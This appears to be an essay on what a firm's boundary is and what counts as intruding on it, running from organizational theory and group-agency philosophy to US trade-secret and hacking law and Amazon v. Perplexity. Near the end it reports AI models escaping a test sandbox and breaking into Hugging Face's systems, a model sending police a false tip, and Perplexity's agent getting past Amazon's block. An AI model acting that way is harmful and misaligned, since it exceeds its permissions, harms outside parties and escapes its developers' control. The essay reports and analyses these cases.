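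The sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further than Thompson. As Ringel and colleagues explain, he saw an organization as a chain of decisions, each building on earlier ones, through which the organization continually reproduces itself. Nothing outside the organization can add a decision to the chain. When flour becomes more expensive, the price of a loaf stays the same until somebody at the bakery decides to raise it, perhaps after checking what the bakery promised the cafés last year.

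Luhmann's boundary is closed by definition, whereas Critch's Markov blanket can leak. Ringel and colleagues argue that researchers can't determine from data how permeable organizations are, because the answer depends on the theory. Somebody does have to choose a definition first, but once an observer has sorted the world into Critch's four parts, how much the boundary leaks is a question of fact.

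The sorting is hard because employees go home. Suppose a baker's child coughs all night and the baker, half asleep, burns a tray of croissants at six. The cough came from outside the bakery, and it helps to predict the burnt tray. Observers who count the baker as part of the firm's inside even at home will record infiltration, but those who treat her as an input that arrives through the door at 4 a.m. will not.

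Suppliers raise the opposite problem, because they often know a good deal about the inside of a firm, and the formula measures only new leaks. When Aisin faxed its drawings to other firms, it used an ordinary outgoing channel, so the formula counts no leak, however much the firms learned. If a visiting engineer had secretly copied the drawings, the copying would have counted as exfiltration, but only when it happened. The score would then have returned to zero until the drawings changed, even if the engineer's employer went on using them.

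To test a boundary around the bakery, a researcher would need to choose a time step and collect months of records of what happens inside the boundary, what crosses it and what happens outside it. The researcher would then check whether the outside records improve a forecast of what the bakery does that already uses the other records. Suppose the bakery's plans and order book leave an even chance that it will bake rye tomorrow, which is one bit of uncertainty. Someone who also reads the mill's internal delivery schedule guesses correctly nine times in ten. This reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the boundary leaks about 0.53 bits a day.

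If the researcher redraws the boundary to include the mill, that leak disappears because the schedule is now inside. But a boundary around the whole world would have no leaks, so a useful test has to penalize size, or at least compare boundaries of similar size. For the fire, the researcher could compare Aisin alone, Aisin plus its suppliers, and Toyota's whole network, before and after February 1.

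Critch's formula requires measuring how much of a firm's next decision an outsider could have predicted. Existing research measures simpler things. *External Communication and Project Performance* (Katz and Tushman, 1979) studied "gatekeepers", people who link a research and development organization to the outside, by comparing the performance ratings of its projects. Such work can show who brings information in and whether projects benefit, but not how predictable the firm's decisions are.

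### Whom the boundary keeps out

Thompson wrote about how boundaries protect the work. Dobusch, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a critical study of boundaries in and around organizations*, ask whom boundaries disadvantage. One study they introduce concerns Indian microfinance lenders, whose field officers make small loans to rural women. The lenders' policies welcome women as field officers, but male line managers keep them out by describing the job as unsafe and too demanding for women. Boundaries can also rank people who are already inside. In another study, women of color at Dutch universities faced disbelief at their achievements and close monitoring of their behavior.

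The criticism applies to buffering too. If the bakery keeps its bakers' hours steady by cutting the contract drivers' rounds whenever orders fall, it shifts the uncertainty to the drivers instead of removing it.

An open-systems theorist can reply that every organization must be selective. A lender that hired every applicant would soon have no money to lend, and a bakery without an order clerk would produce less bread. Dobusch and colleagues largely accept this and add that boundaries can protect people with little power. In New Zealand, home-care employers set limits on "professional" contact partly to keep clients' emotional needs from overwhelming staff, although Māori care workers found that these limits hindered good care.

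The reply shows that a firm needs some filter, but it doesn't justify any particular one. The microfinance lenders' filter may even harm their business, since women officers might understand the borrowers better. Suppose such a lender asks an AI agent to sort job applications and to respect how the organization works. If the agent followed the written policy, it would consider women. But past hiring is a better guide to where the boundary lies in practice, and an agent that followed it would keep rejecting women.

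## The view that a firm can be an agent in its own right

A system can maintain its own boundary without believing or wanting anything, as a bacterium presumably does. But some lawyers and philosophers think a company can also be an agent, with beliefs and aims that may differ from those of everyone who works there.

Lawyers argued about the idea first. The German legal historian Otto von Gierke thought that organized groups were real persons, not just names for collections of people. *The Historical Development of the Common-Law Conception of a Corporation* (1903) placed him at one extreme of opinion for regarding a corporation as a real, living being, and the French jurist Léon Duguit at the other for regarding it as only the shadow of a name. Gierke's position, which lawyers call real entity theory, dominated legal debates about corporations from about 1900 to 1930. The introduction to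 a translation of *The Social Role of Private Law* explains that he also thought social groups gave the law its unity, and that he rejected abstract Roman categories such as person, property and contract.

Modern versions of the theory no longer claim that a firm is a living being. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (2025) separates the organization, a social entity with a structure of its own, from the company, which is a legal vehicle. It accepts that corporations act only through people and need a statute to exist. This is close to the distinction between the bakery as a working arrangement and the baking company in the register. But a structure of its own is not enough to make a firm an agent, since a city's traffic also has a structure that no driver chose, and nobody considers traffic an agent.

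### French's argument from decision structures

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that corporations can be moral persons. He started from Donald Davidson's account of action, which holds that someone is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under some true description of it. French looked for such descriptions that fit a company but not the individuals in it. He found them in what he called the corporation's internal decision structure, a chart of who decides what, together with rules for recognizing which decisions count as the corporation's.

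Suppose the baking company now has three directors and a policy of buying equipment only if it will pay for itself within five years. The directors approve a new oven. One is doing a favor for a cousin who sells ovens, another wants to go home, and the third likes new machines. The minutes record a purchase under the five-year policy. On French's account, the company intentionally bought the oven to raise profits, although none of the directors approved it for that reason.

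Critics objected that such charts and rules often don't reflect how companies make decisions. In this example, the cousin probably explains the purchase better than the policy. French could count favors and habits as part of the decision structure, but then it would be hard to tell the company's reasons from those of its most powerful people. So the argument shows that we can describe the purchase as the company's act, but not that this description explains anything.

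### Three directors and an oven

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offered a stronger argument in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. It relies on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

Suppose the directors, Asha, Ben and Carol, agree that the company should buy a second oven if and only if two things are true: the cafés will order enough extra bread to keep it busy, and the company can afford the loan. They answer each question as follows.

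| | Enough orders? | Loan affordable? | Buy the oven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carol | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The directors all accept that the conclusion, r, is true exactly when both premises, p and q, are true. Each director is consistent, since Ben and Carol each reject one premise and so are right to reject r. The board is inconsistent, because a majority accepts each premise but a majority also rejects r.

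This can easily happen without anyone noticing. The board might vote in January that orders will rise, and tell the cafés so. In February it might vote that the loan is affordable, and tell the bank. In March it votes against the oven. When the bank asks why, the board can't give a reason without contradicting something it has already said.

One remedy is to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, which List and Pettit call the premise-based procedure. The company then decides to buy the oven, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Alternatively, the board could vote only on the oven and take no position on the premises. That avoids the contradiction but leaves the company without reasons to apply to its next decision. The board could also look at the contradictory votes and reconsider one of the premises.

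*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives a more extreme case with three judges and three premises. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Every judge therefore thinks the defendant isn't liable, but a majority accepts each premise, so under the premise-based procedure the court finds him liable.

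The general problem would remain under a different remedy. List explains that a democratic group can't always follow the majority on each of several logically connected questions and still hold consistent views.

### What does and doesn't reduce to the directors

Imagine another board on which Asha still accepts both premises but Ben and Carol reject both. Each director has the same opinion about the oven as before, with one in favor and two against. But a majority now rejects each premise, so under the premise-based procedure the company decides not to buy it. The same procedure has led to opposite decisions, so someone who knows only what each director thinks about the oven can't work out what the company thinks about it.

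Someone who knows the procedure and how every director answered every question can easily work out the company's views. List and Pettit accept this. They say that the company's views depend on its members' views taken together, and that there is nothing mysterious about this.

They also claim that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that a group depends on its members in too complicated a way for us to predict the group from them. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that this doesn't follow from their premises. The objection seems right, at least for the oven. The voting puzzle shows that we can't reduce the company's view on a question to the directors' views on that same question, but we might still reduce it to everything the directors think and the rules they follow. In a company with thousands of staff, that calculation may be hopeless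 in practice, but so is predicting the weather from air molecules.

### Conditions for agency and three firms

List and Pettit define an agent by what it does rather than what it is made of. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on the second in light of the first. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes these conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. List allows that even a thermostat might qualify, since it registers the room's temperature, has a target and switches the heating on. Agency therefore comes in degrees. To be a group agent, a firm must also be an agent over and above its members, which is a harder test to meet.

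A shop that its founder runs alone meets the three conditions, but only because she does. Saying that the shop wants to open on Sundays adds nothing to saying that she does. This could gradually change if she hired staff and gave them rules. If her assistants apply a pricing policy while she is away, even when she would have made an exception, the shop has moved slightly toward having a view of its own.

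A large corporation is a much better candidate for agency. It has forecasts and accounts that represent its situation, targets and budgets that set its aims, and departments that act on both. An airline that has ordered forty aircraft will probably keep preparing for them after its chief executive leaves, so its plans don't depend on one person's wishes. But size doesn't guarantee agency. If the sales department expects 10,000 orders and the factory is preparing for 8,000, the corporation has no single belief about demand until somebody corrects the mismatch.

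On this view, a shell company with no staff is not an agent. It may have a bank account and a director who signs whatever the owner's lawyer sends, but nothing in the company takes in new information or acts on it. The owner is the agent, and she uses the company. That might change if software ran the account. The bakery's property company, which only collects rent, is close to being a shell of this kind.

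So separate legal persons are not always separate agents. Salomon's boot company was legally a separate person from Salomon, but hardly a separate agent. Likewise, several subsidiaries that follow one plan from head office may be a single agent.

It is less clear where a group agent ends. List distinguishes people who carry out a group's decisions, such as managers, from people who authorize them and people who design the organization. The authorizers can include regulators, but a food inspector is clearly not part of the bakery. One plausible test is whether someone takes part in the company's judgment or only gives it evidence. Ben's vote on next year's orders partly makes up the company's view, whereas the mill's forecast is only evidence the board may consider and reject. On that test, the contract drivers are outside the company unless the bakery gives them a say in planning the rounds.

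### The individualist reply

Many philosophers think that talk of a group's beliefs and intentions is shorthand for talk about its members. Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that groups have beliefs only metaphorically. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. List agrees about the working class, because it has no way of making decisions. But Quinton's translation fails for the board, because "the company thinks it should buy the oven" can be true even when most directors think it shouldn't.

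Kirk Ludwig's version of individualism is harder to answer. In *From plural to institutional agency* (2017), he argues that we can understand the actions of corporations and states entirely through the agency of individuals, using concepts that we already need for individuals. When three directors approve an oven, there is one event with three agents, and the company is not a fourth. Individualists can say that the directors agreed to act on whatever their procedure produced, even if most of them don't favor the oven. Similarly, two friends who toss a coin to decide where to eat may end up in a restaurant neither would have chosen. The result binds them because they accepted it, but it doesn't give the pair a preference of its own.

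One of List's two answers is an analogy with the body. A person's movements depend on her muscles and visual cortex, but we say that she acted, not that her cortex did. List thinks a company's acts likewise belong to the company as a whole, even though they depend on what its members do. The analogy shows that the idea is coherent, but an individualist will reply that directors, unlike muscles, have reasons of their own.

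The other answer comes from the philosophy of science. If the best explanations of something's behavior require it to have a property, we have good but not conclusive grounds to think it does. Physicists accept forces for this reason. List argues that social scientists similarly can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and cites textbook economics, which describes a firm as maximizing expected profit given its beliefs about the market.

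Several of the economists who have studied firms most closely stopped treating them as single decision-makers. Jensen and Meckling compared a firm's behavior to that of the wheat market, and Grossman and Hart explained a firm's boundary by the incentives of individual managers. But economists who predict how an airline will respond to a rise in fuel prices usually do treat it as one agent, and they would struggle to make the same prediction from a list of its employees' intentions. Treating a firm as an agent is therefore very useful in some explanations, but whether it is indispensable probably depends on how much detail a rival explanation may use.

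Moral concerns partly motivate the debate. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found bad safety standards throughout the operating company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. If companies can be responsible agents, the company itself can be blamed. List admits that this doesn't prove they are such agents. A gap in responsibility might just be an unfortunate fact, as when a freak movement of pedestrians causes a stampede and nobody has done anything wrong. He proposes that powerful organizations should have to show, before they receive a charter or license, that they have procedures for judging whether their own actions are right. An individualist could support that too, as a duty on the people who run the organizations.

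The two sides also disagree about what an outsider can do to a firm. Suppose an AI agent working for a rival bakery persuades the company secretary to put only the last question, about the oven, to a vote. No director has heard a lie or changed her mind, but the company now rejects an oven that it would have bought. If the company is an agent, the rival's AI has tampered with its reasoning, whereas an individualist would say the AI has interfered with an agreement among three people. Both views give the AI a reason not to interfere in this way, which a rule protecting only the company's assets would not cover.

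### Whether anyone can owe a company anything

Being an agent is different from mattering morally. A newborn baby matters but can't weigh right against wrong. A chess program pursues a goal, but on most views switching it off doesn't wrong it. But the two are hard to separate for companies. Amy Sepinwall describes two conflicting worries: if corporations aren't moral agents, we can't blame them, but if they are, we may have to grant them moral rights and then legal ones. The philosopher Tom Donaldson tried to avoid both results by calling corporations moral agents but not moral persons. Sepinwall sympathizes with this aim but argues that the strategy fails as its supporters have developed it.

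List tries to keep agency and rights apart by asking what gives anything a claim on us. List settles on consciousness, or the potential for it, as a necessary condition, meaning that there has to be something it is like to be that thing. Requiring membership of the human species instead would leave out animals, requiring beliefs and goals would let in self-driving cars as well as British Petroleum, and requiring the capacity for moral judgment would let in some companies but leave out great apes.

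List thinks companies fail this test. On some leading theories, consciousness needs massive, fast feedback of the kind found in the human cortex, and the emails and meetings that connect a company's staff are nothing like that. List accepts that a population wired together to copy a brain, neuron by neuron, might be a candidate, but calls this science fiction. The point is open to dispute, since the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Still, it seems much more likely that the people in a company are conscious and the company itself is not.

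*Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?* (Silver 2019) argues that philosophers who accept corporate agency should go further. Kenneth Silver holds that anyone who credits corporations with most of the capacities of an agent should conclude that corporations themselves can be worthy of moral consideration. He grants that it sounds absurd to say McDonald's has moral rights that deserve protection. He also distinguishes what we owe a corporation from what we owe its members, since a duty to keep a contract with a company might really be a duty to the people in it.

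Anand Vaidya (2025), in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, reads Silver as basing corporations' moral standing on sentience, the capacity to feel. Vaidya agrees that corporations have moral standing, but argues that it depends on intelligence tied to preferences, which corporations have, and doesn't require consciousness.

If Vaidya is right, List's evidence about the cortex is irrelevant. But Vaidya's view has awkward implications for companies. A board can quickly replace a company's aims, and if the directors, staff and owners all welcomed the change, it is hard to see whom it would harm. The same three people could also form ten committees, each with its own rules and goals, and apparently create ten new beings with claims on everybody else. A defender could reply that these claims would be very weak. It is more natural to conclude that a preference makes a claim on us only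 if somebody would mind its frustration, and that in a company only the people would mind.

Silver's challenge is strongest against those who think human beings have rights solely because they are agents. It is weaker against List, who never based anyone's rights on agency. But List's position depends on consciousness being necessary for such rights, a claim he calls plausible but doesn't prove.

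### What protection survives if only people matter

*The normative standing of group agents* (2012) explains that List and Pettit want the law to grant companies rights, but more limited ones than individuals have. List calls these derivative rights. Doctors may prescribe drugs because patients benefit from a system that allows it, not because doctors matter more than other people. Companies similarly need to own property, hire staff, sign contracts and go to court, and they should have these rights as long as the whole arrangement serves human beings and perhaps some animals. By the same reasoning, a company's right to spend money on political speech, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*, would be justified only if it benefited society. List considers that benefit contentious at best, and thinks that calling the company a legal person doesn't help to justify the right.

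Most ordinary protections pass this test. An AI that empties the bakery's account hurts the owner, the staff who are owed wages and the mill that is owed £80,000. Tampering with the board's vote also hurts people, because the bank and the cafés rely on the company to act on what it has told them. These people would be hurt even if the bakery had no feelings and were not an agent.

If a company's boundary matters only because of the people it affects, the company has no claim to exist for its own sake. A bakery owner who wants to retire can close the business without wronging anybody if the bakers have better jobs to go to, the creditors are paid and the cafés have found another supplier. If Silver or Vaidya is right, the bakery itself might be another party to consider. A company whose continued operation harms people more than it helps them also has no claim to continue for its own sake.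 Critch's fear of industries that no longer need humans would then be a reason to withdraw those industries' protection. If their boundaries mattered in themselves, that would at least count against withdrawing it.

This doesn't allow an AI to break into the bakery whenever it calculates that people would benefit. List's test applies to the system of rights as a whole, and a system that let any outsider override a company's property rights or decisions would do little for the people who depend on them. The bank lends money for the oven because it expects the company still to own the oven next year, even if an AI thinks of a better use for it.

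## What counts as intruding on a firm

Suppose a rival sets out to harm the bakery. Someone who thinks a firm is only a cheaper way of contracting would say the rival intrudes when it gets a baker, driver or supplier to break a contract. For Grossman and Hart, the rival intrudes when it takes over a decision that falls under the owner's residual control rights, such as what to bake in the ovens. For Hansmann and Kraakman, it intrudes when it does anything that removes assets from the pool the creditors rely on. An open-systems theorist would object when the rival bypasses the people who decide what reaches the bakers. And if the company is an agent in its own right, the rival intrudes by tampering with how the company makes decisions.

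American law, which supplies most of the leading cases, has no general offense of intruding on a firm. Separate rules cover secrets, computers and contracts, and an act that one of them allows may break another. For most of what follows, then, the bakery is in California.

### Secrets and how people learn them

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A croissant recipe probably qualifies if the bakery keeps it in a locked office and shows it only to bakers who have promised confidentiality. If the owner pins the recipe up beside the till, she loses the protection, even if the recipe is valuable.

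The law also forbids only some ways of learning a secret. The Act's list of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or getting someone else to break one.

The best-known case about what counts as "improper" is much older than the Act. In 1969 somebody hired two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to photograph a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas. The plant would make methanol by a secret process, and because it had no roof yet, part of its layout was visible from directly overhead. The Christophers took sixteen pictures from a plane and refused to name their client. They argued that they had flown in public airspace and had not trespassed or broken anyone's confidence.

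In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court held that DuPont could sue photographers who had taken pictures of its unfinished plant from a plane, even though they hadn't trespassed. The pictures could have revealed DuPont's secret process for making methanol. The judges expected a company to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but said that roofing over an unfinished plant would be an enormous expense to prevent "nothing more than a school boy's trick". So a person can intrude on a firm without trespassing or touching anything the firm owns. A defender of the asset view would have to reply that the process itself was the asset, and that DuPont was losing the ability to keep others from using it.

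The same court said that a competitor may reverse engineer a process by working it out from the finished product, and the 2016 Act expressly permits this too. The Supreme Court gave the main reason in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), a dispute over large crystals used to detect radiation. Several of Kewanee's employees had left for a new company, Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within about nine months. Bicron argued that state trade secret law undermined federal patent law. Inventors have to publish an invention to patent it, and few would bother if secrecy gave them an equally strong monopoly.

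The Court upheld the state trade secret law because it gives much weaker protection than a patent. The Court compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve, since trade secret law allows reverse engineering, among other things. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), it struck down a Florida statute that restricted reverse engineering by banning boatbuilders from copying an unpatented hull with a mold made from the hull itself.

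Critch's measure of exfiltration puts the line in about the same place. What a rival learns by eating a croissant from the counter isn't a leak, but the photographs of DuPont's half-built plant are, as long as we count the plant as inside the firm.

### Distillation

A company that sells access to an AI model sells the model's answers, roughly as a bakery sells croissants. A competitor can collect millions of these answers and train its own model to give similar ones, which AI developers call distillation. The competitor never sees the original model's weights, and the seller still has them afterwards.

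On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

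The Chinese officials are right that the technique is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. The American companies also supplied the answers themselves, through a service they offered to customers. If a boatbuilder may make a mold from a competitor's hull, it's hard to see why trade secret law should stop someone from learning from a competitor's answers.

The American complaint is stronger under contract law. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, and a customer who accepts those terms and then trains a rival model has broken them. A company that had been refused service and opened accounts under false names would be in a worse position, because trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret. Even then, the American companies would have to identify a secret obtained through the false accounts.

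They could try to rely on a case about life insurance. Compulife sold access to a database of premiums, and anyone could get single quotes from it free on a website. People working for a competitor used a program to request more than 43 million quotes, covering every combination of personal details in two ZIP codes. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that taking the quotes could still be improper even though they were public. Reading a few was harmless, but taking enough of them might amount to taking the database. The court cited the Beaumont flight as an example of improperly collecting what was in plain view. Four years later it upheld a finding that the competitor's side had misappropriated Compulife's secret.

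The comparison only partly works, because 43 million quotes are a large piece of the database itself, while someone who distills a model gets a second model that behaves somewhat like the first, without copying the first model itself. An American company would have a better claim if it hid part of its model's output, such as the step-by-step reasoning, and a customer used deceptive prompts to extract it. Without such deception, distillation looks like a breach of contract by a customer rather than an intrusion by an outsider.

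### Messages, gates and public pages

Now suppose the rival wants only to use the bakery's computers, not to learn its secrets. In the late 1990s Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel told him to stop and tried to block his messages, but he got around the blocks by sending from different computers. He took employees off his list if they asked.

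Intel sued for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. A stranger who walks into the bakery's kitchen trespasses on land even if he touches nothing, but the owner of movable property generally has to show some harm to the thing or to her use of it. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three, because his emails hadn't damaged or slowed Intel's computers. Employees had lost time reading and discussing the emails, but the majority didn't count that as an injury to the computers. Richard Mosk, a dissenting judge, thought the majority had confused the public internet with a company's private network.

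*Hamidi* is a setback for the open-systems view. Under that ruling, a purchasing agent that bypasses a bakery's order clerk doesn't trespass on the bakery's computers unless its messages impair them.

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to search only for police work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was allowed into the database and the department's policy restricted only his purpose. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) explains that the question became whether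 a gate is up or down, meaning whether the person is allowed into that computer or that part of it. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates.

Public web pages are open to anyone. hiQ Labs used software to copy public profiles from LinkedIn, a practice called scraping, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that copying publicly available data isn't access without authorization. But according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

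The rival can therefore copy the price list from the bakery's public website without breaking the CFAA, but guessing the owner's password to read the order book would break it. If the rival has an account on the bakery's ordering page and uses it for something the terms forbid, the bakery's remedy is probably a claim for breach of contract.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

These cases didn't settle what happens when a customer with a valid password lets an AI agent into a password-protected account. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions about where to click, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out. If the user is logged in, the Assistant can see account pages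 and buy things.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon told Perplexity that its agent wasn't welcome, but Perplexity declined to give the agent's traffic a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

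In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) argued that Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for instance by not letting them add an item to a delivery already being prepared. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California statute. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easy.

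The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete customer data that the agents had collected there. Chesney found that the Assistant had users' permission but not Amazon's, and held that it needed both.

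She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a competing social network and used Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, to send promotional messages. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. The judges imagined a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank, the bank can throw him out even though he has his friend's permission.

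Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report on the investor site Stockopedia.

The panel decided otherwise on August 4 and lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, breaks the reasoning into two steps. The judges first asked whether Perplexity's servers communicated with Amazon's, and found that only the user's browser did. They then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon's servers, and decided that the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help. Wilson Sonsini stresses how much this conclusion depended on the product's design.

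The Assistant itself could not be the intruder either. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy's blog post on the ruling, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), quotes the definition of "whoever" they used, which includes corporations, so Perplexity could have been the one who accessed the computers.

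The judges also worried that Amazon's reading might make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. They found the evidence of harm weak. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, it consisted largely of claims that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, and of security concerns the judges found unconvincing.

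ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. A developer with more control over its agent, or one whose servers contact the website directly, might still count as the one who enters. The panel also didn't rule on tort claims, and it said in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service.

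#### Whose errand it was

Amazon asked for a new hearing before eleven judges. It argued that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then chooses the store, presents the user's stored login and clicks through the secured pages. In that case the user never decided to visit Amazon. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's conclusion that Perplexity "made all the decisions and took all the actions".

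This objection is a good one because the panel's test depends on which machine sends the request, and that can change without any change in what the user wants or what Amazon's servers receive. Many newer agents run on their developers' computers. Like a rule based on contract wording, the test is easy to apply but also easy to get around, and Wilson Sonsini already advises developers to avoid direct connections to other people's websites.

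Wu would ask instead whose task the agent is carrying out. While the task is the user's, the agent should have the user's right to enter, wherever it runs. It loses that right if the developer uses the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting Amazon's prices for another product. On this test, buying the paper towels is still the user's task, though the answer might change if Perplexity picked the store that paid it the most.

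Wu's test handles changes in technology better than the panel's, but it gives the firm little say. The bakery can normally turn away a courier it doesn't trust, even one on an honest errand for a regular customer. Wu answers that hacking law is the wrong tool for this, since Amazon can close the accounts of customers who break its terms. Nothing in the court record suggests that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant, which is understandable, since doing so would lose it customers.

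If Perplexity isn't responsible for the visits, those customers may be, a question the law professor Eric Goldman raises in commenting on McCarthy's post. Goldman thinks it would be bad if people had to check the terms of every website before sending software there, but also sees why the law might back an owner who has clearly said no.

#### What has happened since

The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter because the August ruling depended heavily on the record of how the Assistant works.

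At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent made by Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon told shoppers in a message on the blocked pages that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such an app should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

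Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, makes purchases on other retailers' sites. That doesn't make Amazon's complaint wrong, but a rule that lets any website owner make an unwelcome agent's developer liable under federal hacking law could also be used against Amazon.

### When nobody sent the intruder

During a test in July 2026, two OpenAI models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. On the asset view, this clearly wronged Hugging Face, because it lost control over who could use its systems. The people who store their work there also have a stake, since they rely on Hugging Face to keep strangers out.

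It is harder to say who is legally responsible for the intrusion. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the models are tools, so they can't have broken the law. Unlike in the Assistant's case, there was no outside customer to hold responsible. That leaves OpenAI, but the CFAA requires intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this. So nobody may have committed a crime, even though a human hacker would go to prison for the same intrusion.

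A civil claim for negligence looks more promising. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had relaxed their usual safeguards, so it had good reason to contain them very carefully. Wu's question also has a fairly clear answer here, because the only errand was OpenAI's. Employment law offers a rough parallel. If a bakery driver runs someone over while rushing to finish a round, the bakery generally has to pay, even if it had told him not to speed. It may not have to pay if he had abandoned the round to visit a friend. The models' conduct is more like the speeding, because they broke their limits while trying to do the task OpenAI had set.

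The two companies resolved the incident between themselves. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then publicly identified its own models as the source. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, report that OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a less restricted model for defending its systems, and that Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, criticizes OpenAI for not saying when it first knew, and notes that the incident wouldn't have triggered a duty to report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. The intrusion might have gone unexplained if the victim had been smaller or the developer less forthcoming.

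In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In one case it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police had invited the public to send tips, so sending one was not an intrusion. The wrong was that the tip was false, which could have wasted detectives' time or misled a victim's family. The police had marked the tip as spam, so their filter seems to have worked.

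Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but took enough responsibility to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That complaint seems fair, because a firm or a police department can only repair a breach it knows about, and when the intruder is a model under test, often only the developer can explain what happened.

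### Which view the law follows

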